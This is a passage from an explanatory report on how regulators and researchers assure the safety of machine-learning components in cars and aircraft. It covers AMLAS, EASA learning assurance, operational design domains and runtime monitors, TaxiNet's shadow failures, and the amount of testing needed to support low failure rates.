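As with pedestrians, the data must serve as much of the specification. Under AMLAS, the team has to justify four properties of the data. Relevance is how well the data match the operating environment. Completeness is how well they cover the listed conditions, and balance is whether each type of sign has enough examples. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels. In the example, each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. The team trains its labellers and checks a sample of their work. The pedestrian proof needed a similar audit to support E3, its premise about labels.

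The example car will drive in Britain, but its images come from Germany. The team removes the images with signs that Britain does not use, and notes that the camera is a different model with the same resolution. A reviewer could still object that Germans drive on the right, so most of the signs stand on the opposite side of the road from signs in Britain. An advantage of the method is that it records the decision where a reviewer can find it.

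Covering every combination of conditions takes many images. The listed conditions have three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but ten images of each remaining combination would still mean thousands of photographs of stop signs, many in rare weather. The team in the example finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It would then need evidence that artificial rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

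During training, the team records each choice and the reason for it. In the example, the developers start from a network used earlier in an autonomous truck, produce many candidates, and pick one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. Such a log helps investigators find the source of an error, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The verification stage provides stronger evidence. The team keeps the verification data away from the developers and collects them with what Paterson and colleagues call an "adversarial mindset". The team deliberately over-represents hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

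DeepCert can add a limited proof. It represents fog as a distortion of the image with a strength between 0 and 1. In an illustrative result, the detector meets its requirement up to a strength of 0.5. The proof covers only simulated fog on the images in the verification set, so the team still has to show that a strength of 0.5 represents thicker fog than any the car will meet. If it doesn't, the team can collect more foggy images and retrain the network, or exclude thick fog from the ODD.

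The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The converted network may perform worse than the one the team verified, so the team repeats its tests on that computer.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, a wildfire detector on a satellite, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These are mostly research applications, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method works in practice.

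### Learning assurance in European aviation

Aviation regulators have reached a similar position, starting from rules for conventional software. Under those rules, engineers trace each requirement to particular lines of code and check that their tests exercise all of the code. Neither step works well for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

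The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded by focusing on the data and the learning process. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the agency said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately on operational data outside those samples. EASA calls its answer learning assurance, meaning all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust.

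Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to detailed design, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. Engineers work down from the requirements to the data and the training, then up to a verified model. They go down again to convert the model for the aircraft's computer, then up through tests of the converted version and the whole system. Verifying the model at the middle peak, before conversion, helps engineers distinguish errors in learning from errors in conversion.

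EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets objectives along this path. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Collins and Airbus, describe the main ones:

- **Data:** applicants define quality requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and verify that the data meet them.
- **Performance:** applicants choose suitable metrics and test the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions.
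- **Generalisation:** applicants give a numerical limit on how far performance may fall on new inputs.
- **Robustness:** applicants show that the model tolerates noise, small changes to its inputs, and adverse conditions.
- **Conversion:** applicants show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour.

The objective on generalisation deals most directly with E1, the premise in the pedestrian proof about images outside the training data, by replacing a universal claim with a number. Because the theoretical limits are loose for large networks, applicants typically add extensive testing, and the number is then reliable only to the extent that the test data match the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers have had little guidance on how to define the ODD.

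### Where the European texts stand

Aviation uses two scales that are easy to confuse. EASA's AI levels describe the role of the human. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. Design assurance levels rank the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect on safety).

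| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | AI Levels 1 and 2, mainly supervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published in November 2025 | AI Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, published in June 2026 | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
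| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard, due on 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, design assurance levels C and D |

Issue 02 gives applicants an early view of what EASA is likely to expect, but it states that its objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step towards making them regulation. It proposes detailed specifications that would apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. These specifications are generic. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry them into the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals.

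Issue 03 extends the guidance to operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper under the agency's current AI roadmap. The wider scope does not mean EASA is ready to approve everything it covers.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, to give both sides of the Atlantic a common process. It follows the same W-shaped path. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only frozen models, which do not keep learning in service.

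The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's current page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The volume of worked use cases is not due until June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried that the standard might not arrive in time to support its rules.

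### An argument for a runway alignment system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. With NASA, it is also considering an alternative to the existing software standards called the Overarching Properties. A product is acceptable if its makers can show that it has all three:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
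- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, test this approach on a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate unit in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, as the experimental taxiing network TaxiNet does. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends corrections to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the study assumes level A.

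One line of the argument runs as follows:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The system works under stated operating conditions, and a filter in each unit blocks images that are too unlike the training data |
| Hazard to the aircraft | The system steers it in the wrong direction |
| Failure of the camera units | Together they supply a dangerously misleading correction |
| Failure of a network | It misreads an image with ordinary noise, tilt or stretching |
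| Requirement | The training data include every known natural variation that can affect the output under the stated conditions |
| Evidence to collect | Tests on separate data, first of the trained network and then of the version on the aircraft's computer |

Paul and colleagues place the requirement on the training data because they cannot write one for the inside of the network. In conventional software, an engineer can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement and show that it is harmless, but nobody can sort neurons this way. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard, then place a requirement on something around it that engineers can control, such as the data or the equipment that receives the output.

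They also accept that a sound network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image. They call this acceptable behaviour for a network but still count it as a failure condition if it could lead to a hazard. The unit that produced the error has no other information with which to detect it, so the flight management system is required to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

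That requirement does not cover the case where two networks make the same mistake, because the three sets then do not all disagree and the system announces nothing. Networks trained on the same images could well make the same mistake, for instance on a wet runway at night. One of the study's two scenarios also has no human to take over, so someone would have to specify what the aircraft does after the announcement.

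The available test results leave large gaps in the evidence. The network learned from 179,327 images that other researchers had made in a flight simulator, all of one runway. On test images, its error at night was four to six times its error in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. A project could exclude night landings, but nobody can judge from the published requirements whether the error at night is too large, because they require the system to compute the aircraft's heading relative to the runway without stating how accurate the result must be. The simulated camera was also on the right wing, so there is no relevant data for the nose and left-wing cameras.

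Paul and colleagues set out to test the structure of the argument and left the evidence to the engineers of a real product, so these gaps are expected. A reviewer can find them quickly because each claim has a stated place in the argument. Paul and colleagues also concede that it is hard to prove that anyone has found all the failure conditions of a system operating in the real world, although their claim of innocuity depends on this.

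### Road vehicles

The car industry divides the subject among several standards. ISO 26262 mainly concerns hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", i.e. hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough. For example, a camera's neural network can work as designed and still miss a stop sign in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles.

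Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported industry guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800. They recommend using AMLAS with a document that covers the wider system, such as ISO 21448 for cars. Engineers using AMLAS start from the safety requirements that the system places on the component and assume that those requirements are right. If the engineers never considered temporary stop signs at roadworks, every later stage could succeed and the car would still be unsafe.

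### The component inside the whole system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same York researchers, places the AMLAS argument at the bottom of a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument that the system's benefits and risks are fairly distributed. Below it, a system argument covers the hazards, the architecture, and what happens inside and outside the defined operating context. Evidence about a model counts only if it supports a claim in the system argument.

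They illustrate the connection with software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The software learned its policy from records of past treatment. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient. Across the same 2,160 cases, clinicians had made a large change in 3 per cent, and the learned policy would have made one in 35 per cent. After the researchers changed the training to penalise large changes and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, its figure fell to 8 per cent.

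A general performance score might not have revealed the problem, because recognising that a sudden change is dangerous requires knowledge of patients. The new rate of 8 per cent is still more than twice that of the clinicians, but some large changes may be right in an emergency, so the rate alone cannot show whether the model is acceptable. That also depends on who reviews the recommendation and how much time they have, both of which belong in the system argument.

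The system can also reduce what the model has to achieve. Habli and colleagues describe a learned component that stabilises a drone. A monitor that blocks unexpectedly large changes of direction reduces the component's contribution to the risk of collision, which may make the requirements on the model "less onerous".

### Good process and the failure rate

The main objection is that careful work does not limit how often a component fails. A team can collect relevant and accurate data, keep a full log and hire independent testers, and its network may still miss 1 sign in 50 in some condition that nobody listed. Such a network is not assured in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. Most of the evidence in the six stages sets no limit on the failure rate, and the test scores give a rate only for the test data.

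According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a similar concern that the ED-324 draft emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements on properties of the model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Paul and colleagues list among their open questions how to assign a failure probability to a model, as engineers do for a conventional sensor.

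Regulators approve conventional aircraft software largely on the basis of process too, and supporters could cite this as a precedent. It helps their case less than it seems to, because the process for conventional software is a way of making sure that engineers understand the code, whereas for a neural network it has to make up for the lack of that understanding.

A better reply is that the safety claim does not have to depend on the network alone. Suppose a shuttle's fixed route has 12 permanent stop signs, and its operator can tolerate one missed sign in 100,000 trips. If the shuttle relies on its camera for every sign, the network may miss no more than about 1 sign in 1.2 million. Now suppose the operator puts the permanent signs on the shuttle's map, and the shuttle stops at each of them regardless of what the camera detects. The network then matters only when a road crew puts up a temporary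 sign. If that happens on 1 trip in 1,000, a network that misses 1 temporary sign in 100 is good enough.

The figures are invented, but constraints can make this much difference. A few hundred well-chosen tests might support the second claim, while no practical number would support the first. The constraints also oblige the operator to keep the map up to date and make sure the shuttle can locate itself. The tests must include temporary signs, which may lean, stand at odd heights or be covered in mud, because a good score on permanent signs would be poor evidence that the network can do its one remaining task.

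Regulators accept this reasoning only in part. EASA's September 2026 paper calls proportionality a "cornerstone" and states that assurance effort should match the risk and the reliance placed on the AI. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes its demands on a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. A company cannot treat a network inside a level A function as level D for that reason alone. It can instead choose a function whose failure would do less harm, or leave the decision to a pilot.

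Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to use them. Collins chose it as a trial because it was only level D. The company described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the function complies with existing rules. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm that its developers can compare it with, whereas the developers of a stop-sign detector have no such reference.

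Level D is thus the highest level with an approved method in these published accounts, and the first edition of ED-324 is to add a common process for level C. EASA has said that it will initially accept no learned components at level A or B. The runway alignment system is only assumed to be level A. The committee writing ED-324 has not agreed on even initial guidance for a real system at that level.

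## Can the permitted conditions be stated in full and recognised in operation?

A constraint on operating conditions helps only if engineers can write down where the permitted conditions end and the system can detect in time that it has left them. This matters most when engineers want to show that the network can be trusted inside a declared domain, because all their evidence about the network comes from inside that domain. It matters less for a guard such as the survey drone's, which needs a limit on the wind but not a list of the conditions in which the network makes errors.

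### From the whole system to the component

Car makers use "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle may drive. EASA calls the conditions for a whole system its operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the learned component inside it. EASA's two sets of conditions can differ, since a component may be sensitive to things that don't affect the rest of the aircraft. EASA requires developers to trace one set to the other.

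*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, published by the German Aerospace Center in February 2026, describes a method for defining the permitted conditions. The developers first describe who will use the system and how, including what happens outside its intended conditions. From this they draw up a table of the operational domain, in which each row includes or excludes certain values. They then split the system into functions and mark those that a learned component will perform. For each component they go through the table again and keep, drop or convert each row. They add anything missing, based on the sensors, standards and existing datasets, and independent experts review the result.

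The worked example covers HCAS and VCAS, the simplified collision avoidance systems for which Christensen and colleagues built their safety nets. VCAS advises climbs and descents, and some of its rows change as follows.

| Operational domain of the whole system | ODD of VCAS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 ft | VCAS uses only the difference between the two aircraft |
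| Climb or descent of up to 5,000 ft/min | The same | VCAS needs this value |
| Horizontal speed from 0 to 600 knots | Dropped | HCAS deals with turns |
| No terrain or buildings in the airspace | Dropped | Other equipment warns of these |
| Not listed | Pilot's reaction time: 0 s | A slower pilot needs an earlier warning |
| Satellite positioning available | Positioning error: none | The developers assume it is negligible |

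The 10,000-foot difference follows from other rows. Two aircraft that each approach at 5,000 feet per minute close that distance in 60 seconds, which is VCAS's look-ahead time.

The ODD for HCAS has 18 rows (16 according to the paper's text), compared with six in an earlier ODD for the same task. The earlier ODD didn't specify the type of the other aircraft, so it would have allowed helicopters.

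The last two rows of the VCAS table are a problem because they specify a reaction time of zero seconds, which nobody can achieve. The value follows earlier research and is harmless in a demonstration, but taken literally it puts every real flight outside the ODD.

The format also has limits. Each row gives a range for one parameter, and the table permits every combination of the included values. Suppose a shuttle may drive at 50 km/h in clear air but only 10 km/h in fog. A table that allows speeds up to 50 km/h and visibility down to 60 metres also allows 50 km/h in fog. The table cannot express timing either, such as a road that stays slippery for an hour after rain. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system. The framework calls for developers to validate that assumption, which nearly amounts to showing that the list is complete.

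### Turning fog into a number

Some conditions are easier to describe than to measure. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) gives the example of a cobbled road, which a sensor may have trouble distinguishing from concrete. The usual remedy is to define such conditions through measurements. One operational design domain (ODD) language described in the paper defines light rain by upper limits on droplet size and rainfall rate.

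*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides fog into five levels by visibility for a self-parking car. Visibility is 1,610 metres or more at level 1, 60 to 244 metres at level 4, and below 60 metres at level 5.

A monitor can check such a range, but the range is a poor guide to what the camera can see. Fog reduces the contrast between a person and the background. By the standard formula, only 5 per cent of the contrast remains at a distance equal to the visibility. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, 61 per cent remains at the clear end of level 4 and 14 per cent at the foggy end, so a network could work at one end and fail at the other. Narrower levels would help, but visibility also does not account for the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the glare of headlights on the droplets, or moisture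 on the lens.

An instrument on the car samples the air around the car, but the network's input depends on the air ahead. If the instrument also averages its readings over 10 seconds to avoid false alarms, a car that enters a fog bank at 50 km/h travels nearly 140 metres before the average fully reflects the fog.

Torens and colleagues avoid much of this by choosing parameters that an aircraft already measures. Their drone uses a network to look for people on a landing pad. Its ODD covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. These limits match the training images, because people look too small from above 50 metres and too large from below 20. A program converts each limit into a line of monitoring code that raises an alarm when the value goes out of range. The team left out time of day and image brightness, which they acknowledge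 also belong in the ODD. Both could easily matter as much as altitude when the input comes from a camera.

### When the values are in range and the conditions are not

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe the ODD in terms of the data a component could receive. Their work contributes to ED-324, the draft aviation standard. In their example, the ODD of a learned component for take-off covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Most data inside those limits are ordinary ("nominal"), but some only appear to be.

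| Type of data | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | None for a monitor, which can reject it |
| Outlier that belongs inside | A heavy cargo aircraft exceeds Mach 0.4 during take-off | The ODD is too narrow |
| Inlier | A scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft | The error moves a bad value into the permitted range |
| Novelty | Both values are in range, but the air is much warmer than in the training data | The ODD doesn't mention temperature |

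The conditions here are new because the speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air. The network receives two values that are each acceptable, but its response suits different conditions.

A second, independent altitude measurement could expose the scaling error. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not work at all for novelty, because anyone who knew to monitor the temperature would have put it in the ODD. The system can still reject an output that is obviously out of range. Otherwise the developers have to find the missing parameter before the aircraft flies.

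### A shadow on the runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a search can work. Testers at Berkeley used a toolkit called VerifAI to test an early version of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, in a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The testers varied the clouds, the rain, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the line, it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Boeing did not tell the testers which images the network had learned from.

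In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent. It tracked the line well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. It also veered off the runway near where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings.

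The failures on clear afternoons were puzzling because the image was bright and the network did very well at noon. The testers then noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed tests using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network, not the steering.

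An ODD of "daylight, no rain" would have included those afternoons. The testers had listed time and cloud, but the problem arose when these combined with the runway's direction and the camera's position. On a runway facing another way, the shadow would appear at different hours, and a rule against clear afternoons would exclude the wrong flights.

The team then retrained the network on the same number of images, taken from a wider range of conditions.

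| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on cloud and time of day, but the crossing was harder to fix. Although the aircraft rarely left the runway there with the extra images, it still strayed by several metres, and its tracking got worse along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues describe the remaining 14 per cent as clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

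The search found a condition that was not among its parameters, which is encouraging for anyone who has to write an operational design domain (ODD). It could find this condition only because the simulator renders shadows.

### An accident inside the limits

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the impact as a collision from the side and pulled the car over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision.

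Cruise had permission to drive on that street at that hour, so a monitor that checked the road, speed, light and weather would have found no violation. The claim that a car is safe inside its ODD also has to cover events that happen there, such as a person ending up under the car. This holds even if such events belong in the hazard analysis and not in a list of operating conditions, as engineers who write ODDs could fairly argue.

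The accident also shows a difficulty with the response to an alarm. Pulling over is a common fallback for a car that has left its ODD, so even if a monitor had detected a problem after the impact, it might have triggered the same manoeuvre.

### Leaving the ODD and meeting unfamiliar data

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the permitted ranges. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data and flags those that look different. If TaxiNet's ODD were "daylight, no rain", the two could give different results.

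| | Input resembles the training data | Input does not |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Late morning on a plain stretch of runway: no alarm | The aircraft's shadow, if the training images lacked it: only the out-of-distribution detector should react |
| Outside the ODD | Light rain, if the developers trained on rainy images too: only the ODD monitor should react | Snow at night: both should react |

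Developers sometimes train on a wider range than the ODD on purpose, because this can make a network more stable.

Out-of-distribution detection needs no list of parameters, which makes it appealing for handling novel inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue that it is a poor framework for designing runtime monitors. A monitor is supposed to catch unsafe predictions, which do not always coincide with unfamiliar inputs.

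Unfamiliar images and images that the network gets wrong can be very different sets. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It makes 20 errors on unfamiliar images and 98 on familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject all 200 unfamiliar images, including 180 that the network got right, and would let through 98 of the 118 errors.

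Developers use such detectors partly because they have little else to measure. In operation nobody supplies the correct answer, so changes in the data serve as a proxy for changes in performance (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*). Of the practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), five had trouble defining measures for a monitor to check. Four could see their models only as black boxes, in some cases because a supplier was protecting its intellectual property, and so had no insight into how the models fail. Interviewees also advised against relying on monitors alone for safety.

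### Learning the boundary

If engineers can't write the boundary by hand, they can try to learn it. They run the system in simulation under many conditions and record its sensor readings and whether it soon violates a safety requirement. They train a monitor on these records to predict violations from recent sensor readings. They then search for runs on which the monitor is wrong, add those to the records, and retrain it.

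The resulting guarantee is statistical. If the engineers test the finished monitor on about 15,000 fresh, independent runs, a standard bound lets them say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. This applies to the simulator and the mix of conditions in it. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that calibrating a monitor's adjustable threshold on data does not make the threshold a formal guarantee.

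*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a monitor that groups past inputs into boxes and marks each box good or bad according to whether the network's answers there were right. The monitor accepts the network's decision if a new input falls in a good box and rejects it if the input falls in a bad one. Each box also has a sample count, which limits how much anyone can claim about it. An input that differs from earlier ones in a way the boxes don't capture could still land in a good box.

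Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learn limits for their parking system with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules fitted to simulated runs. The published rules need checking. For the same light and fog, one rule places a car outside the ODD above 43.79 km/h, while another places it inside the ODD above 56.64 km/h if the rain is below a certain rate. In heavier rain, the rules place the car inside the ODD at fog values up to about 2,615 and outside it at higher values. If that value is visibility in metres, as in their table of fog levels, the rules allow the car to drive in thick fog but not in clearer air. An engineer can notice such problems by reading the decision tree, which would be much harder with a neural network.

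Their main proposal is a score that combines the operating conditions with uncertainty about the network. They estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines this estimate with the weather, the lighting, the car's speed, and how well the training and test data cover the relevant scenarios. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities.

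In a driving simulator, the team changed the weather during a run and calculated the score as the car drove. The published demonstration doesn't report how often the score fell before the car failed to detect a pedestrian, or how often it fell for no reason, so readers can't tell whether the score would work as an alarm.

### Counting failures by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August, measure how well a component works in each part of its ODD. They divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk. (The division resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs, but each situation gets its own evidence and not its own backup.) If the detector has found r people in a situation and missed s, then

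expected detection rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They first tried the method on an artificial example with eight situations and known failure rates, and after 5,000 trials the estimates had converged on the true values. They then trained a current object detector on a large set of driving images and tested it on 10,000 others.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
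|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate hides the result for fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs, the overall rate stayed at 65.3 per cent but its uncertainty was 21 times as high. These rates are weak evidence about accidents, because a distant, half-hidden person counts the same as someone directly in front of the car.

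A project could use the table to exclude fog at dawn and dusk, or to collect more images in those conditions. Excluding them requires the car to recognise them. The evaluation doesn't test whether it can, because the weather and time of day came from labels in the dataset.

Herd and colleagues examined what happens when evidence is assigned to the wrong situation. If the system assigns a probability of 80 per cent to one situation and 20 per cent to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for the first and 0.2 to that for the second. To simulate mistakes, they moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into harder situations. Small amounts of moved evidence visibly raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk, where there was little other evidence to dilute them.

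By Herd and colleagues' formula, misfiling 1 per cent of the clear-day evidence as fog evidence would raise the calculated detection rate in fog from 25 to about 51 per cent and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. A car that occasionally mistook a clear day for fog would therefore wrongly become more confident in its detection in fog. In this situation, the formula contradicts their report that uncertainty grows as more evidence is misfiled, and their conclusion that such mistakes do not lead to overconfidence.

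Dividing situations more finely would reveal more but leave less evidence for each one. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the overall figure does not account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of.

### What a trial could settle

Supporters of declared domains can argue that an ODD only has to list the conditions that noticeably change how often the component fails, and that a project can narrow the domain until few of those remain. Aviation has worked this way for decades. A flight envelope leaves out most facts about the atmosphere, and aircraft still fly safely inside it.

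Engineers who prefer guards can reasonably object to the comparison with a flight envelope. The envelope works because engineers know from aerodynamics why a wing stalls, and therefore which quantities to list. Nobody has a comparable theory of what disturbs a camera network. Even according to the German Aerospace Center's framework, developers can't tell which patterns in the data matter most to a model. A list drawn up without such a theory could have gaps anywhere, and a monitor that follows the list would have the same gaps.

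The argument for declared domains is stronger than the argument for the guard when the component is like VCAS, which receives a few numbers whose meaning engineers understand. For cameras on public streets, the guard has the stronger argument, because none of these evaluations shows a monitor catching conditions that its designers left out.

A project can test whether its own list of permitted conditions is complete and whether its system can recognise those conditions in operation. The team would freeze the ODD and the monitor, then run the system under human supervision at a site or in a season that the designers had not used. They would need an independent record of the right answers, such as the aircraft's surveyed position. For each failure, they would check whether every listed condition was in range and whether the monitor had raised an alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

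If the component fails while a listed condition is out of range and the monitor raises no timely alarm, the fault is in recognition. If it fails with every listed condition in range, the team would look for an unlisted condition, such as the angle of the sun, that predicts the failures. The team would also count false alarms, since a monitor that always raised the alarm would catch every departure from the permitted range. The list is still incomplete if each new site adds a parameter, but if several sites in a row add none, the team has some evidence that the list is good enough for similar sites. For TaxiNet, a sensible first trial would be on a clear afternoon, on a runway that points in a different direction.

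## What failure rate can evidence gathered inside the limits support?

Trials of this kind can suggest that a component's list of permitted conditions is complete enough and that the system detects in time when it leaves them. The project still has to show how often the component fails within those conditions, and whether that rate is low enough for the job.

The strictest targets come from aviation. US rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the rate can be no worse than about one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

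Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 3 per 10 million hours at 30 mph. A self-driving car that was ten times safer would still fall short of the aviation target by a factor of 30. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, thinks ten times is nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess said even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If the public expects driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the cars' target is about as strict as an airliner's.

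### What testing alone can show

If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. To see why, treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn), so the chance of surviving 2n hours, given that it has survived n, is

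∫e^(−2λn) dλ / ∫e^(−λn) dλ = (1/2n) / (1/n) = 1/2

Claiming a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running continuously, testing would take more than a century.

A similar rule applies to components that act on demand, such as a stop-sign detector. If the probability of failure on each demand is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if n random, independent demands produce no failures, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, the detector has to get 2,995 right in a row.

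Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, got a similar result for road testing. Strigini (2021) quotes their estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

A single failure raises the number of demands required from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the developers respond by retraining the network, they have a different component, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

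"Random" and "independent" are hard conditions to meet. The tests have to be drawn from the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in use, and something has to judge every result correctly. For the stop-sign detector, all the camera frames of one sign count as a single demand. A team that uses AMLAS, the York method, must also reweight its verification results before it can quote a failure rate, because the data deliberately over-represent hard cases.

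### How prior confidence multiplies test hours

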